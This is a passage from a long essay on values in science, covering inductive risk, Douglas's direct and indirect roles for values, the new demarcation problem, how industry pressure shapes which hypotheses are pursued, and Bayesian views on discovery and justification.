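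The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to decisions that scientists make long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. Her main case was dioxin, an industrial pollutant that toxicologists had tested on rats. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours and sometimes disagreed about what they saw. In 1990, a panel paid for by the paper industry re-examined the slides from one study and found fewer cancers than the original pathologist had reported.

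How a pathologist classifies unclear slides can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose 50 rats received a chemical and 50 did not. Among the dosed rats, 9 have clear tumours and another 6 have growths that might be tumours. Among the others, 4 have clear tumours and 1 has a doubtful growth. The difference between the groups is not significant at the 5 per cent level if the pathologist counts only clear tumours (9 against 4), but it is significant if the pathologist also counts the doubtful growths (15 against 5).

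Toxicologists also have to choose a significance level and decide whether to assume that small doses are harmless. Each choice makes one kind of error more likely and the other less likely. A false positive leads to needless regulation that costs the industry money, and a false negative leaves people exposed to a poison. Douglas concluded that toxicologists should consider both consequences when making these choices.

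She did not want values to replace evidence, so she distinguished two roles for them. Values play a direct role when they are themselves reasons for a choice. They play an indirect role when they help to determine how much evidence is enough, given the costs of error. She also separated the internal phases of research, in which scientists gather and interpret evidence and accept theories, from external ones, such as choosing a topic or deciding whether to publish. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, sets out her position in a table like this one, to which examples have been added here:

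| | Direct role | Indirect role |
|---|---|---|
| Internal phases | Illegitimate: calling a growth harmless because the chemical is profitable | Legitimate: counting doubtful growths because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm |
| External phases | Legitimate: refusing to experiment on animals because it is cruel | Legitimate: avoiding an animal experiment in case one's moral reasons for allowing it are mistaken |

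Douglas justifies the single prohibition on the grounds that "values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so". The distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to apply. A pathologist who hates the chemical industry and one who worries about missing cancers may produce the same count, and observers can tell them apart only by seeing what each does in other cases. If the worried pathologist judges the slides without knowing which rats received the chemical, and would use a stricter rule if false alarms became more costly, then the costs of error are guiding the count.

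### Can scientists pass the decision on?

Elliott reports that most philosophers who work on science and values now reject the value-free ideal. Its remaining defenders have developed Jeffrey's proposal in two ways. One is deferral, which Gregor Betz and Robert Hudson recommend. Toxicologists would report their evidence to policy makers, who would decide whether it was strong enough to call a chemical carcinogenic. Elected officials, unlike toxicologists, have some authority to weigh jobs against lives.

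Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown replied in 2017 that a research project involves far too many choices for scientists to defer them all. The pathologist with doubtful slides could report both counts, 9 against 4 and 15 against 5, and let officials choose. But ten independent choices with two options each would produce 1,024 analyses. Computers can run them all, and scientists could report how many show an effect, which would help a regulator a good deal. Someone would still have to decide which analyses were reasonable enough to include, so deferral reduces the influence of scientists' values but doesn't remove it.

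Betz also recommends hedging. Scientists can weaken a claim until there is almost no risk that it is false, for example by saying only that some data suggest a chemical might cause cancer. Elliott answers that such claims are little use to policy makers, so deciding how much to hedge is itself a value judgement. He is right, but this damages the ideal less than he suggests, because wanting to be useful gives scientists a reason to say more without making what they say any better supported. The greater danger of hedging is that a weak statement can mislead when the evidence is strong. A scientist who told smokers in 1965 that cigarettes "might possibly" be harmful would have said nothing false, but would have understated the evidence and helped the tobacco companies.

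### Does the argument show only that scientists can be wrong?

Uygun-Tunc and Tunc defend the ideal more ambitiously. They divide the argument from inductive risk into a claim that scientific standards alone cannot fix how much evidence is enough, and a claim that social values may therefore fix it. They take the first claim to amount to fallibilism, the doctrine that people can know things without being certain of them. Any fallibilist must work out where to draw the line between enough evidence and too little, they argue, and social values do not solve that problem. Suppose researchers who are anxious not to miss a drug that causes breast cancer raise the significance level from 5 to 9 per cent. The researchers still cannot explain why a result just under 9 per cent should count when one just over it does not.

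Uygun-Tunc and Tunc compare the problem of setting a threshold for evidence to the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Heaps exist even though nobody can name the number, and scientists can likewise choose a sensible region for the threshold by balancing discovery against accuracy, both of which are scientific aims. Particle physicists demand far stronger statistical evidence than psychologists, which Uygun-Tunc and Tunc attribute to differences in sample size and in how many of the tested hypotheses are likely to be true. Shared standards also let scientists compare and combine studies, which would be harder if each team set its own level.

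A threshold can be vague without being arbitrary, but the difficulty for the value-free ideal is how to weigh two kinds of error, which has little to do with precision. Sample sizes and the proportion of true hypotheses help researchers calculate how many false alarms and missed effects a threshold will produce, but don't determine how many missed effects are as bad as one false alarm. A conventional threshold implies an answer even if nobody intended one. If a chemical doubles the rate of cancer from 10 to 20 per cent, a test on two groups of 50 rats at the 5 per cent level will miss the effect more than two times in three. The same test raises a false alarm about a harmless chemical at most about one time in twenty. That balance favours manufacturers over people who drink water containing the chemical. Toxicologists could improve matters, without making any value judgement about the evidence,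 by reporting that their test was too weak to detect such an effect.

Uygun-Tunc and Tunc have a stronger objection to letting social values set the threshold. If scientists may move the standard of proof without limit, they can lower it until almost any hypothesis passes or raise it until none does. An indirect role for values then has the same results as wishful thinking. Douglas therefore needs a rule for how far values may move the threshold. If that rule rests only on concern for truth, they argue, her position reverts to the value-free ideal. They also warn of a circle, because policy makers use scientific findings to manage risks, but under Douglas's proposal attitudes to risk have already shaped those findings. For example, a regulator who adds a safety margin to an already cautious finding may be allowing for the same risk twice.

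The formula supplies part of the missing rule. It ties the threshold to actual costs, so a scientist cannot move it at will, and it requires p to be an honest estimate. Scientists can also prevent double counting by saying how cautious they have been. But the formula does not determine whose costs count or how to compare money with lives, and people who disagree about these questions will set different thresholds for the same evidence. *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), a revised version of the paper, presents freedom from values as an ideal for controlling error over the long run and across a community. This ideal is more plausible for knowledge that scientists will build on for decades than for a verdict that a regulator needs within days.

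In *For Values in Science*, Brown reviews many recent defences of the ideal and finds that they generally fail. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* accepts Rudner's concern for society but argues, against his conclusion, that anyone who takes that concern seriously should not want individual working scientists to weigh social consequences.

### Mixed claims

In *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann pointed out that Rudner's followers and their opponents both assume that values never help to determine what the evidence supports. Lewens challenges this assumption using "mixed" claims, which the philosopher Anna Alexandrova identified in 2018. A mixed claim is an empirical claim in which the definition of at least one term depends on a value judgement. One of her examples is that happiness is not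 always conducive to well-being. To test this claim, a psychologist needs to know what well-being is, which is partly a question about what makes a life go well.

Douglas could reply that the value judgement comes before the research. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Public Health England at first counted every death after a positive test as a Covid death. One of its directors said it had chosen this definition to avoid underestimating deaths. Later it counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Officials had practical reasons for each definition, but once they had chosen one, the number of deaths that met it was a matter of fact.

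Lewens answers that sometimes the research consists of choosing the definition. In 2012 Richard Frankham and nine other biologists asked which definition of "species" would best serve conservation. One definition counts an isolated population as a separate species if biologists can reliably tell it apart from others. Frankham and his colleagues argued against it because small, isolated populations become inbred, and managers are less likely to bring in mates from elsewhere if they regard the other animals as a different species. Their case relied on the value of conserving biodiversity as well as on facts about genetics. Lewens denies that this is wishful thinking, because critics can challenge an ethical argument for irrelevance or error, just as they can an empirical one.

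In the example, values do support a conclusion that scientists published in a journal, but that conclusion is about which definition conservationists ought to use. Values unsurprisingly bear on what people ought to do, but they do not bear on whether two populations can interbreed. Douglas's more recent, narrower rule is that normative claims give no support to descriptive ones, and Frankham's paper is consistent with it. Lewens leaves open whether values could ever support a purely descriptive claim.

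### The new demarcation problem

If some influences of values are legitimate and others are not, scientists need a way to tell them apart. Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt named this task in *The new demarcation problem* (2022). The old demarcation problem, which occupied Popper, was how to distinguish science from pseudoscience. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for the new one:

- Role: values may help to set the standard of proof but may not count as evidence, as Douglas holds.
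- Convention: scientists should keep to their field's agreed standards for managing the risk of error, or say openly that they have departed from them.
- Right values: only values that survive ethical scrutiny should influence research.
- Democratic endorsement: scientists should use values that the public or its representatives have chosen by a fair procedure.
- Criticism: any values may enter if the community is open to effective criticism, as Longino holds.

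Research on bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen, shows why a criterion of convention is useful. *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction* (de Melo-Martín, 2024) describes industry studies that used a strain of rat with very little sensitivity to oestrogen. Some studies included a group of rats that received DES, a drug known to act like oestrogen, and even these rats showed no effect. The researchers should have concluded that the strain was unsuitable. Instead, they left the DES group out of their publications, and readers concluded that bisphenol A was safer than the evidence warranted. A company might have claimed that it was only guarding against false alarms, but it had concealed the method it used to do so.

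De Melo-Martín separates two problems that a criterion might address. One is distortion, in which values, even admirable ones, make results unreliable or misleading. The other is imposition, in which scientists' or funders' values shape decisions that affect people who do not share them. A study can be honest about its standards and still impose them on others, so a rule that solves one problem may not solve the other. Wagner similarly concludes in *No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”?* (2022) that cases from fifty years of environmental and health policy are too varied for a single criterion.

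Democratic endorsement addresses imposition most directly, but it faces two objections. Winsberg argues that the public cannot simply give scientists its values. The values in Rudner's argument are weights on outcomes, such as how much schooling a society would give up to save a certain number of lives in an epidemic. A survey that finds strong support for both health and education does not provide these weights. People may not know their own weights until they face a particular choice, and scientists cannot easily separate their own weights from their judgements of probability.

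The other objection would hold even if scientists knew exactly what the public valued. *Managing Values in Science* (2026), a Virginia Tech paper with the same main title as Winsberg's, argues that systematic alignment with democratically endorsed values would make science less able to help the public improve those values. Suppose most voters care little about farm workers. Toxicologists who adopted that attitude would demand very strong evidence before reporting that a pesticide harms these workers. They would report fewer harms, and voters would have less reason to start caring. The paper instead proposes "systematic value pluralism", which could secure legitimacy and public trust while leaving scientists able to help the public improve its values. This is a good objection to making every scientist follow the majority, though a democracy might itself choose to fund research from several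 points of view.

Requiring the right values would avoid dependence on the majority, but people disagree about which values are right. In *El nuevo problema de la demarcación*, Requejo Aramendi (2026) examines the limits of this strategy and of the hope that a more diverse profession will supply the right values. People's values do not always follow from their experiences, so recruiting scientists from neglected groups does not guarantee any particular outlook.

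### What a lobby may tell a scientist

People outside science often know more than scientists do about the costs of error. Patients know what it is like to wait for a drug, and AIDS activists described this to American regulators in the 1980s. A manufacturer knows what a recall would cost. If scientists thought that approving a useless drug was as bad as withholding an effective one, their threshold for approval would be a 0.5 probability that the drug works. If patients then showed them that withholding an effective drug is four times as bad, the threshold would fall to 0.2. The patients would have given a good reason for the change, whether or not they had any influence.

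A threat works differently. Suppose a company will withdraw a scientist's funding if the scientist accepts that its product is harmful, and let K be the cost of losing the funding. The scientist pays K for accepting the hypothesis whether it is true or false, so the expected cost of accepting becomes (1 − p) × C1 + K. The threshold that best serves the scientist is then:

p > (C1 + K) / (C1 + C2)

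With C1 and C2 both at 5, the threshold without the threat is 0.5, so a scientist with a probability of 0.6 should accept the hypothesis. If K is 3, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the scientist keeps quiet. Decision theory alone permits this, because it takes people's preferences as given, but Douglas's distinction rules it out. The scientist bears K even when the conclusion is correct, so K is not a cost of error. Counting it would give the company's wishes a direct role in what the scientist accepts.

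On Douglas's view, then, a lobby may inform scientists of the costs of error, but its power is no reason to change the threshold. In practice, a lobby's information is hard to separate from its power, because powerful groups are better at making their costs known. A company can estimate within weeks what a needless ban would cost it. The people its product might harm may not know they are at risk, and nobody speaks for them. Scientists who consider only the costs others bring to them will set a threshold that favours the best-organised groups, even without threats. To avoid this, they have to look for the people whom the opposite mistake would harm.

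## The view that choosing what to pursue is a stage of its own

Many philosophers think that pursuit, the decision to spend effort on an idea, fits neither of Reichenbach's two contexts. Scientists choose what to pursue before they can test it, which suggests discovery. But they also give reasons for their choices and criticise one another's, which they would not do with a source of ideas like Kekulé's dream. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, concludes that a strict separation of discovery from justification is impossible here. Some philosophers therefore divide inquiry into generating an idea, pursuing it and assessing it. A company that fears a finding can interfere at the pursuit stage, by paying for other research so that nobody looks, or years later, by threatening the scientists who are about to announce it.

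Treating pursuit as a separate stage also helps with what Rachel and Larry Laudan called the problem of innovation. A new theory has usually passed fewer tests than the theory it challenges. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theories, no new theory could gain enough support to compete. Scientists can avoid this by working on a theory without accepting it, but they then need some way to tell which poorly supported ideas deserve the work.

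### Hanson on surprising facts

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought that scientists reason their way towards hypotheses as well as away from them. He developed an idea of Charles Sanders Peirce, who called such reasoning abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hanson's schema of 1960, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists encounter some surprising phenomena.
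2. The phenomena would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H were true, because they would follow from it.
3. There is therefore good reason to develop a hypothesis of type H.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, saw curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Most doctors believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. But if some bacteria lived in the lining and inflamed it, that would explain what Warren saw, so he and his colleague Barry Marshall had a reason to investigate whether bacteria cause ulcers. They did not yet have enough reason to believe it, because much of the research at the time supported the theory that acid caused ulcers. Later work showed that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers.

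Critics object that the schema is too permissive. Warren's bacteria would have been equally unsurprising if they had settled in tissue that acid had already damaged, or if somebody had contaminated the samples. By the schema's standard, each of these hypotheses is worth developing, but no laboratory has time for every explanation that would fit. They also point out that a hypothesis of type H already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it by then, and Hanson does not explain how.

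Both objections are correct, but the one about how a hypothesis is first thought of matters little if the schema describes pursuit instead of invention. Hanson concludes only that a type of hypothesis deserves more work. He lacks a way to rank the candidates.

### Reasons to work on a theory before believing it

In 1977, Larry Laudan proposed ranking theories differently for acceptance and for pursuit. In the "context of acceptance", scientists choose which theory to treat as if it were true, and he thought they should prefer the one that has solved the most important problems. In the "context of pursuit", they choose what to work on, and he held that it is always rational to pursue the approach that is solving new problems fastest. A scientist can even alternate between working on two inconsistent theories.

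Laudan's example was the atomic theory that John Dalton proposed in the early nineteenth century. Chemists already had a theory of "elective affinities", which held that each element combines more readily with some elements than with others, and that theory had been successful for a century. Dalton's theory faced serious problems, but it implied that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, which gave chemists many atomic weights to work out.

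Fischer finds several faults in this rule. The first chemists to take up Dalton's theory had no rate of progress to judge it by. A past rate also does not show what will happen next. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 and have found no new fundamental particle since, but that may reflect the limits of their present machines. Von Eckardt (1990) makes further criticisms in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, using the dispute over whether cognitive science is worth pursuing as the main case.

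Fischer mentions only in a note the fault in Laudan's rule that matters most for the dispute over social pressure. A theory's rate of progress depends on how many people work on it. If colleagues ridicule an idea until only two researchers will work on it, the idea will progress slowly, and under Laudan's rule those two should then give it up.

Other philosophers have looked for signs of promise in the theory itself. Laurie Anne Whitt considered useful analogies and experimental strategies as well as the theory's record. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, for example, showed physicists which quantities to look for. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer ask how coherent a theory would be if somebody finished it. By that standard, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was worth pursuing in the early twentieth century because one claim had the potential to explain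 both the matching coastlines and the matching fossils of distant continents.

Fischer adds that experiments need appraisal too, for qualities such as a clear signal and a simple design. Physicists would like to test theories at the energies where gravity affects single particles. With current technology, that would take a collider about ten million kilometres in size, so a theory that only such a machine could test offers experimenters little to do.

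Peirce had suggested treating the whole question as one of economics. In Fischer's version, the value of pursuing a project is:

pursuitworthiness = expected gain in knowledge − cost

The expected gain is what scientists would learn from each possible result, weighted by its probability. Invented numbers show why it can be rational to pursue a hypothesis that is probably false:

| | Bold hypothesis | Safe hypothesis |
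|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is true | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gain if it proves true | 100 | 10 |
| Gain if it proves false | 5 | 5 |
| Expected gain | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| Cost | 8 | 8 |
| Pursuitworthiness | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Fischer warns that nobody can actually do this calculation, since knowledge and money have no common unit and scientists cannot list every possible result in advance. Still, the formula shows how a funder can change which project a researcher chooses. Suppose a company offers to pay 7 of the 8 units that the safe project costs. The researcher's own cost falls to 1, the safe project now scores 8.5 for that researcher, and he or she chooses it over the bold one. The company has not changed how likely either hypothesis is or how much anyone would learn from testing it.

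A grant can be a perfectly good reason to take up a project, though it is not a merit of the theory being studied. In a similar case, Will Fleisher, who has written on what counts as a proper reason for pursuit, imagines a scientist called Sammy who works better after eating sandwiches and so prefers a laboratory near a sandwich shop. Fleisher dismisses the sandwiches as too weak a consideration. Fischer replies that a large enough boost to research would then have to count, but as a merit of the laboratory, not of the theory studied there.

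### Planning and mutual adjustment

Outside pressure, including from those who pay for the work, can do harm before testing begins. Even if every test is sound and exposes the false hypotheses, a society can end up with well-tested answers to the wrong questions. In the 1930s and 1940s, two scientists in Britain drew opposite conclusions from this danger.

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a communist, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that British research was poor and badly organised, and that much of it served profit or preparation for war while people went without decent food and housing. He proposed that scientists plan their work together to meet human needs, as he believed they were doing in the Soviet Union. Bernal thought industry and the armed forces were already steering research, so planning would direct it to better ends rather than interfere with a free science.

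Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, became his leading opponent. In Moscow in 1935, he had heard the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin explain that pure science would have no place under socialism. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi imagined a team that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Helpers who each take a share of the pieces and work alone will get almost nowhere. If they all wait for orders from one supervisor, they can go no faster than the supervisor can think. They do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the rest can see what has become possible.

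Scientists coordinate their work by reading one another's results and choosing their next problem accordingly. Polanyi called this "coordination by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives". A ministry that assigns the problems breaks the link between what one scientist has just found and what others try next. It also cannot foresee what will prove useful. Polanyi recalled that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio for a practical use of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded that July.

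Polanyi's argument works well against a planner who dictates each step, but less well against one who only sets the goals, because the helpers in the story have already agreed which puzzle to finish. By watching one another, they learn where the next piece goes, but not whether they should be doing a different puzzle. In Polanyi's republic, established scientists would decide which work deserved posts and money. He accepted this social pressure and objected only to pressure from outside.

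Fischer discusses the philosopher Jamie Shaw's examination of studies that compare reviewers' scores for papers and proposals with their later success. The scores predicted success to some extent for up to about five years, but not beyond. Shaw concludes that experts can rank projects with an urgent practical deadline, such as developing a vaccine during an epidemic, but should treat all proposals for research without one as equally promising. Fischer thinks this goes too far, because basic research has deadlines of its own. If particle physicists stop building experiments for a generation, nobody will know how to build the next one. But he agrees that success is easier to predict when a project answers a well-defined need, which supports Bernal's position on vaccines and Polanyi's on relativity.

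### Kitcher on who should set the agenda

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks that choosing which problem to pursue always involves values. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he points out that scientists look for significant truths, and that what counts as significant depends on what people care about and on what earlier generations needed. In the 1990s the United States paid for the Human Genome Project but gave up on a particle collider that would have cost far more. Physicists had defended the collider as a step towards a complete theory of matter. Kitcher agrees that such knowledge is worth having, but money, talent and equipment are limited, so anyone who asks for them is assuming that this knowledge is worth more than anything else they could be used for.

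Kitcher proposes an ideal, which he calls well-ordered science, for deciding whose values should guide the choice of research. He imagines a group of people who represent the range of outlooks in a society. They start from their own preferences, then revise them after experts explain what each line of research might reveal and how people might use it, and after listening to one another's needs. Experts then estimate each project's chances of success, and the group divides the budget, by agreement if possible and otherwise by a vote. Science is well ordered if the actual agenda matches what this group would choose, and if scientists carry it out efficiently and by morally acceptable methods.

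Kitcher's ideal is a standard for criticising the agenda. He does not want ministers to convene such a group for every grant, and he fears a simple vote by people who know little about the options. The standard is awkward because nobody can observe a deliberation that never takes place, so any lobby can claim that the group would have backed its project. Still, some cases are clear. Drug companies neglect diseases whose victims are too poor to pay, and it is hard to believe that a group including those victims would agree to this.

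On this view, a lobby's influence is illegitimate when it wins without having to hear anyone else's needs, not merely because it comes from outside science. Kitcher gives the public no say over the results of experiments, so a follower of Reichenbach could accept his whole proposal.

### Research that may be wrong to pursue

Kitcher also argues that scientists should sometimes leave a question alone. He imagines a society in which one group is worse off than others, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally unsuited to certain work. Most people now deny this belief in public, but many still half hold it. Kitcher thinks that scientists should not investigate whether the belief is true if all of the following conditions hold:

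- Findings that seem to support the belief would revive it, while findings against it would change few minds.
- A revival would make the group's lives worse, for example because the government would cut programmes that help them.
- People tend to think the evidence for the belief is stronger than it is.
- The research will probably be inconclusive, so that a reliable assessment would give the belief a probability of about 0.5.
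- The bias is so strong that most people would take such evidence as close to proof.

The group can then expect to lose from the research and has no prospect of gaining. If it is wrong to do what will probably harm people who are already badly off, the research is wrong. Kitcher suspects that some studies of differences between races and sexes meet these conditions. He cites a long series of claims about such differences, beginning with nineteenth-century measurements of skulls, that many people accepted until somebody exposed the flaws. He admits that establishing the first two conditions would take detailed sociological work.

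One objection is that the same argument would have stopped Galileo and Darwin, whose ideas also distressed people. Kitcher replies that almost everyone in their societies believed the opposite, so the bias was against them. People who announce natural inequalities today may be defying their colleagues, but they are telling much of the public what it already suspects. Another objection is that exceptions would erode free inquiry. Kitcher would allow exceptions only in clear cases.

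A harder problem is that somebody has to predict that the evidence will be inconclusive before anyone has collected it. The people making that prediction may have biases too, including a wish not to know. Kitcher asks only that scientists hold back. He does not want governments to enforce his conclusion, because a ban would encourage people to think that the authorities were hiding the truth, which would strengthen the belief that worried him.

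### Okruhlik on the best of a biased set

Bernal, Polanyi and Kitcher were mostly concerned with which questions scientists answer. The Canadian philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik argued that pressure on discovery can also affect the answers, even if scientists test their hypotheses perfectly. The argument in Okruhlik (1994), *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, has five steps:

1. Scientists cannot compare a hypothesis with nature directly, or with every possible rival. They compare it with the rivals that somebody has proposed and developed far enough to test.
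2. Social influences affect which rivals people propose and develop.
3. If these influences have acted on all the rivals in the same way, the rivals may all share a bias.
4. A flawless comparison will then pick the best of a biased set.
5. Social influences on discovery therefore reach the content of the science that people accept.

Suppose that workers at a dye factory are developing bladder tumours, and that the company pays for all the research. Doctors who want its money propose smoking, diet and heredity as explanations. All three rest on the false assumption that the cause lies in the workers and not in the factory. An impeccable study finds that smokers fall ill one and a half times as often as non-smokers, while diet and family history make no difference. Smoking goes into the textbooks as the main cause. Nobody has sorted the patients by job, so nobody has noticed that the men who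 mix the dye fall ill twenty times as often as the other workers.

Okruhlik's own cases involve shared assumptions about men and women, which no company has to enforce. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd later documented such a case. She reviewed 21 evolutionary explanations of the female orgasm and found that 20 assumed natural selection had favoured it for some purpose. The other treated it as a by-product, which Lloyd thinks is the most plausible account.

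Okruhlik used the argument against Larry Laudan, who had answered sociologists by saying that scientists rarely face more than a handful of serious rival theories and can usually find good reasons to prefer one. Okruhlik replied that this does not explain why scientists had those theories to choose from and no others. In her view, Laudan could not hold both that theory choice is a comparison of available rivals and that the origin of those rivals is irrelevant to it.

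Defenders of the separation view can reply that the comparison is still sound, since smoking explains the tumours better than diet or heredity, whoever paid for the study. They are right, but this is a much weaker claim than that smoking is the cause of the tumours, and doctors need the stronger claim to protect the workers. To justify the stronger claim, they need to know how hard anyone looked for other rival explanations, which is one reason to examine the context of discovery, as Harding recommended.

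*Biology and Society* finds something right in Okruhlik's argument but doubts that her examples are typical, because many come from subjects where the evidence constrained theories only loosely. Where experiments are plentiful and precise, scientists should be able to tell that a set of rival theories is bad, because even the best of them will keep failing.

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing*, objects to the first step. Scientists do more than compare theories. They say, for example, that DNA is a double helix, not merely that this structure is better than the others proposed. A defender may say that if scientists can judge a theory probably true, missing rivals do not matter. Dellsén answers that they matter to that judgement as well, because learning of a new theory can lower the probability of an old one. In the decade after 1905, physicists lost confidence in Hendrik Lorentz's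 theory of the ether because Einstein had given them an alternative, although they gathered little new evidence about Lorentz's theory.

In the dye factory example, suppose doctors at first give smoking a probability of 0.6, diet and heredity 0.15 each, and causes nobody has thought of 0.1. Then somebody suggests the dye. The doctors find it plausible enough to give it 0.5, and they keep 0.05 for causes still unthought of. The original three, which had 0.9 between them, now share 0.45. If each is halved, smoking falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though nobody has examined another patient. As long as the company kept the dye out of the discussion, smoking looked twice as probable as it should have.

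Pressure can add rival hypotheses as well as remove them. Dellsén's example is Fisher, the tobacco industry's consultant. In addition to his hidden gene hypothesis, Fisher suggested that the early stages of lung cancer might cause an irritation that leads people to smoke. Such suggestions could make the link between smoking and cancer look weaker than it was, at least until researchers had tested them.

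Pursuit also affects what evidence exists. *How Values in Scientific Discovery and Pursuit Alter Theory Appraisal* (Elliott and McKaughan, 2009) draws on pollution research to identify three ways in which values at this stage influence later judgements: through the choice of questions, the design of experiments, and the creation and further investigation of hypotheses. Okruhlik illustrates the influence on design with an experiment on rhesus monkeys. C. R. Carpenter believed that dominant males kept order in a troop, so he removed them to see what would happen. He did not remove other monkeys for comparison, so he could not tell whether losing any member would have had the same effect.

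Elliott and McKaughan add that a new theory can "transform what appeared to be irrelevant facts into crucial pieces of evidence". The dye factory's wage books, which record who worked in the mixing room, were of no medical interest until someone suspected the dye. A company that discourages this suspicion therefore does not need to falsify or hide the books.

Doctors can partly correct for this if they know about it. A doctor who learned that the company had paid for only three lines of research could assign a probability much higher than 0.1 to a cause nobody had proposed, and would then be less confident that smoking was responsible. The company's motives would be a reason to think that the search had been too narrow and to look at the wage books, but they would not be evidence that the dye was dangerous.

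## Does the origin of a claim bear on its support?

If a doctor trusts a study of bladder tumours less after learning who chose its hypotheses, the doctor is using a claim's history to judge how well supported it is. On a strict reading of the separation view, this is a mistake. Popper held that how an idea arises is irrelevant to its logical analysis, and logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of its origin.

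Suppose a fortune teller announces that a man has diabetes. The announcement is no evidence either way, because fortune tellers' customers fall ill as often as other people, and it does not weaken the diagnosis if a blood test later shows the disease. A doctor's hunch that the man has diabetes would give his wife some reason to worry before the test, because such hunches are right more often than chance. But the hunch matters only as a substitute for evidence she does not have yet. Once she knows his symptoms and the test result, the hunch adds no further support.

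Probability theory supports this reasoning. Let H be a hypothesis, E all the evidence that bears on it, and G the story of how somebody came to think of it. The separation view then amounts to:

P(H | E and G) = P(H | E)

In other words, anyone who already has all the evidence can learn how the hypothesis arose without becoming more or less confident in it.

The equation is easy to misuse because it is safe only if E already includes everything in G that bears on H, and philosophers disagree about how much that is. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, criticises a common argument that it cannot matter whether scientists had the evidence before they proposed a hypothesis, because the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence. Maher accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows, because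 the fact that somebody predicted the evidence may itself be part of the total evidence, as Herbert Simon pointed out in 1955.

### Plausibility before testing

Scientists often find a hypothesis plausible or absurd before they test it. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher who had studied with Reichenbach, thought Kuhn had misunderstood these judgements. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) recalls being so shocked by Kuhn's rejection of the distinction between the two contexts that he put *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* down unfinished. When he returned to it, he decided Kuhn had relied on too simple an account of testing, in which scientists deduce a consequence from a hypothesis and count the hypothesis as supported if the consequence turns out true.

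That account leaves out how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, so judgements of plausibility seem to belong to discovery. Kuhn had shown that scientists cannot choose between theories without such judgements. If these judgements belong to discovery, then discovery helps determine what scientists accept, and the distinction between discovery and justification looks misconceived.

Salmon replied that Bayes's theorem does have a place for them. For two rival theories, T1 and T2, it gives:

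P(T1 | E) / P(T2 | E) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(E | T1) / P(E | T2)]

The first fraction on the right compares the theories' prior probabilities, or how probable they were before the new evidence. Louis de Broglie's proposal that particles of matter also behave as waves, for example, gained plausibility from the analogy with light before anyone had tested it. The second fraction compares the theories' likelihoods, or how probable each theory makes the new evidence. Salmon assigned Kuhn's values of simplicity and consistency with other theories to the priors, and accuracy, scope and fruitfulness to the likelihoods.

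Sometimes the priors decide the comparison. In 1979 scientists found an unusual concentration of the metal iridium in Italian rock from about the time the dinosaurs died out. Some blamed an asteroid or comet and others blamed volcanoes, and each side worked out a scenario that explained the evidence. If both scenarios imply everything observed so far, both likelihoods are 1. A geologist who found the impact three times as plausible as the volcanoes beforehand will still find it three times as plausible afterwards. Scientists then need evidence that is more likely under one scenario than the other. A large impact should have left a crater, and in 1991 geologists identified one of about the right age in Mexico.

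Salmon concluded that the distinction survives and that judgements of plausibility belong to justification. His reasoning is convincing for arguments such as de Broglie's analogy, which anyone can examine without knowing how de Broglie came to think of it. Thomas Nickles makes a related point about "generative" justification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as deriving a claim from established results. The derivation shows how somebody could have discovered the claim, and it supports the claim equally well even if the actual discoverer took another route.

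Social pressure can also affect a conclusion through priors. Some Bayesians allow a person to start from any prior that is consistent with their other degrees of belief. A geologist whose colleagues laugh at talk of asteroids might then start from one in a thousand, and their ridicule would affect the probability calculated with the theorem. Salmon considered this extreme subjectivism a severe obstacle. He preferred to treat a prior as a scientist's rough summary of a large body of knowledge, much of it impossible to state in full. A follower of Reichenbach can therefore accept Salmon's argument but insist that priors need reasons like any other judgement.

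Reichenbach wanted to base the prior probability of a hypothesis on how often similar hypotheses had succeeded. Salmon did not think Reichenbach had made a convincing case. But under this proposal, a hypothesis's origin could legitimately bear on its support, since two hypotheses might be similar because the same method produced them.

### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A theory can therefore predict data that were already known. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the example of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before Einstein. Many philosophers say that general relativity predicted the orbit, because Einstein seems not to have used it in building the theory.

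Many scientists and philosophers, Whewell among them, have thought that successful predictions support a theory more strongly than data already known when it was proposed. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements in a table and described three unknown ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical until they found the first two, gallium and scandium, later in the decade. After that they expected to find the third. Maher argues that the extra data alone cannot explain this change, because the number of elements supporting the table had risen only from 62 to 64. He concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted the two new elements.

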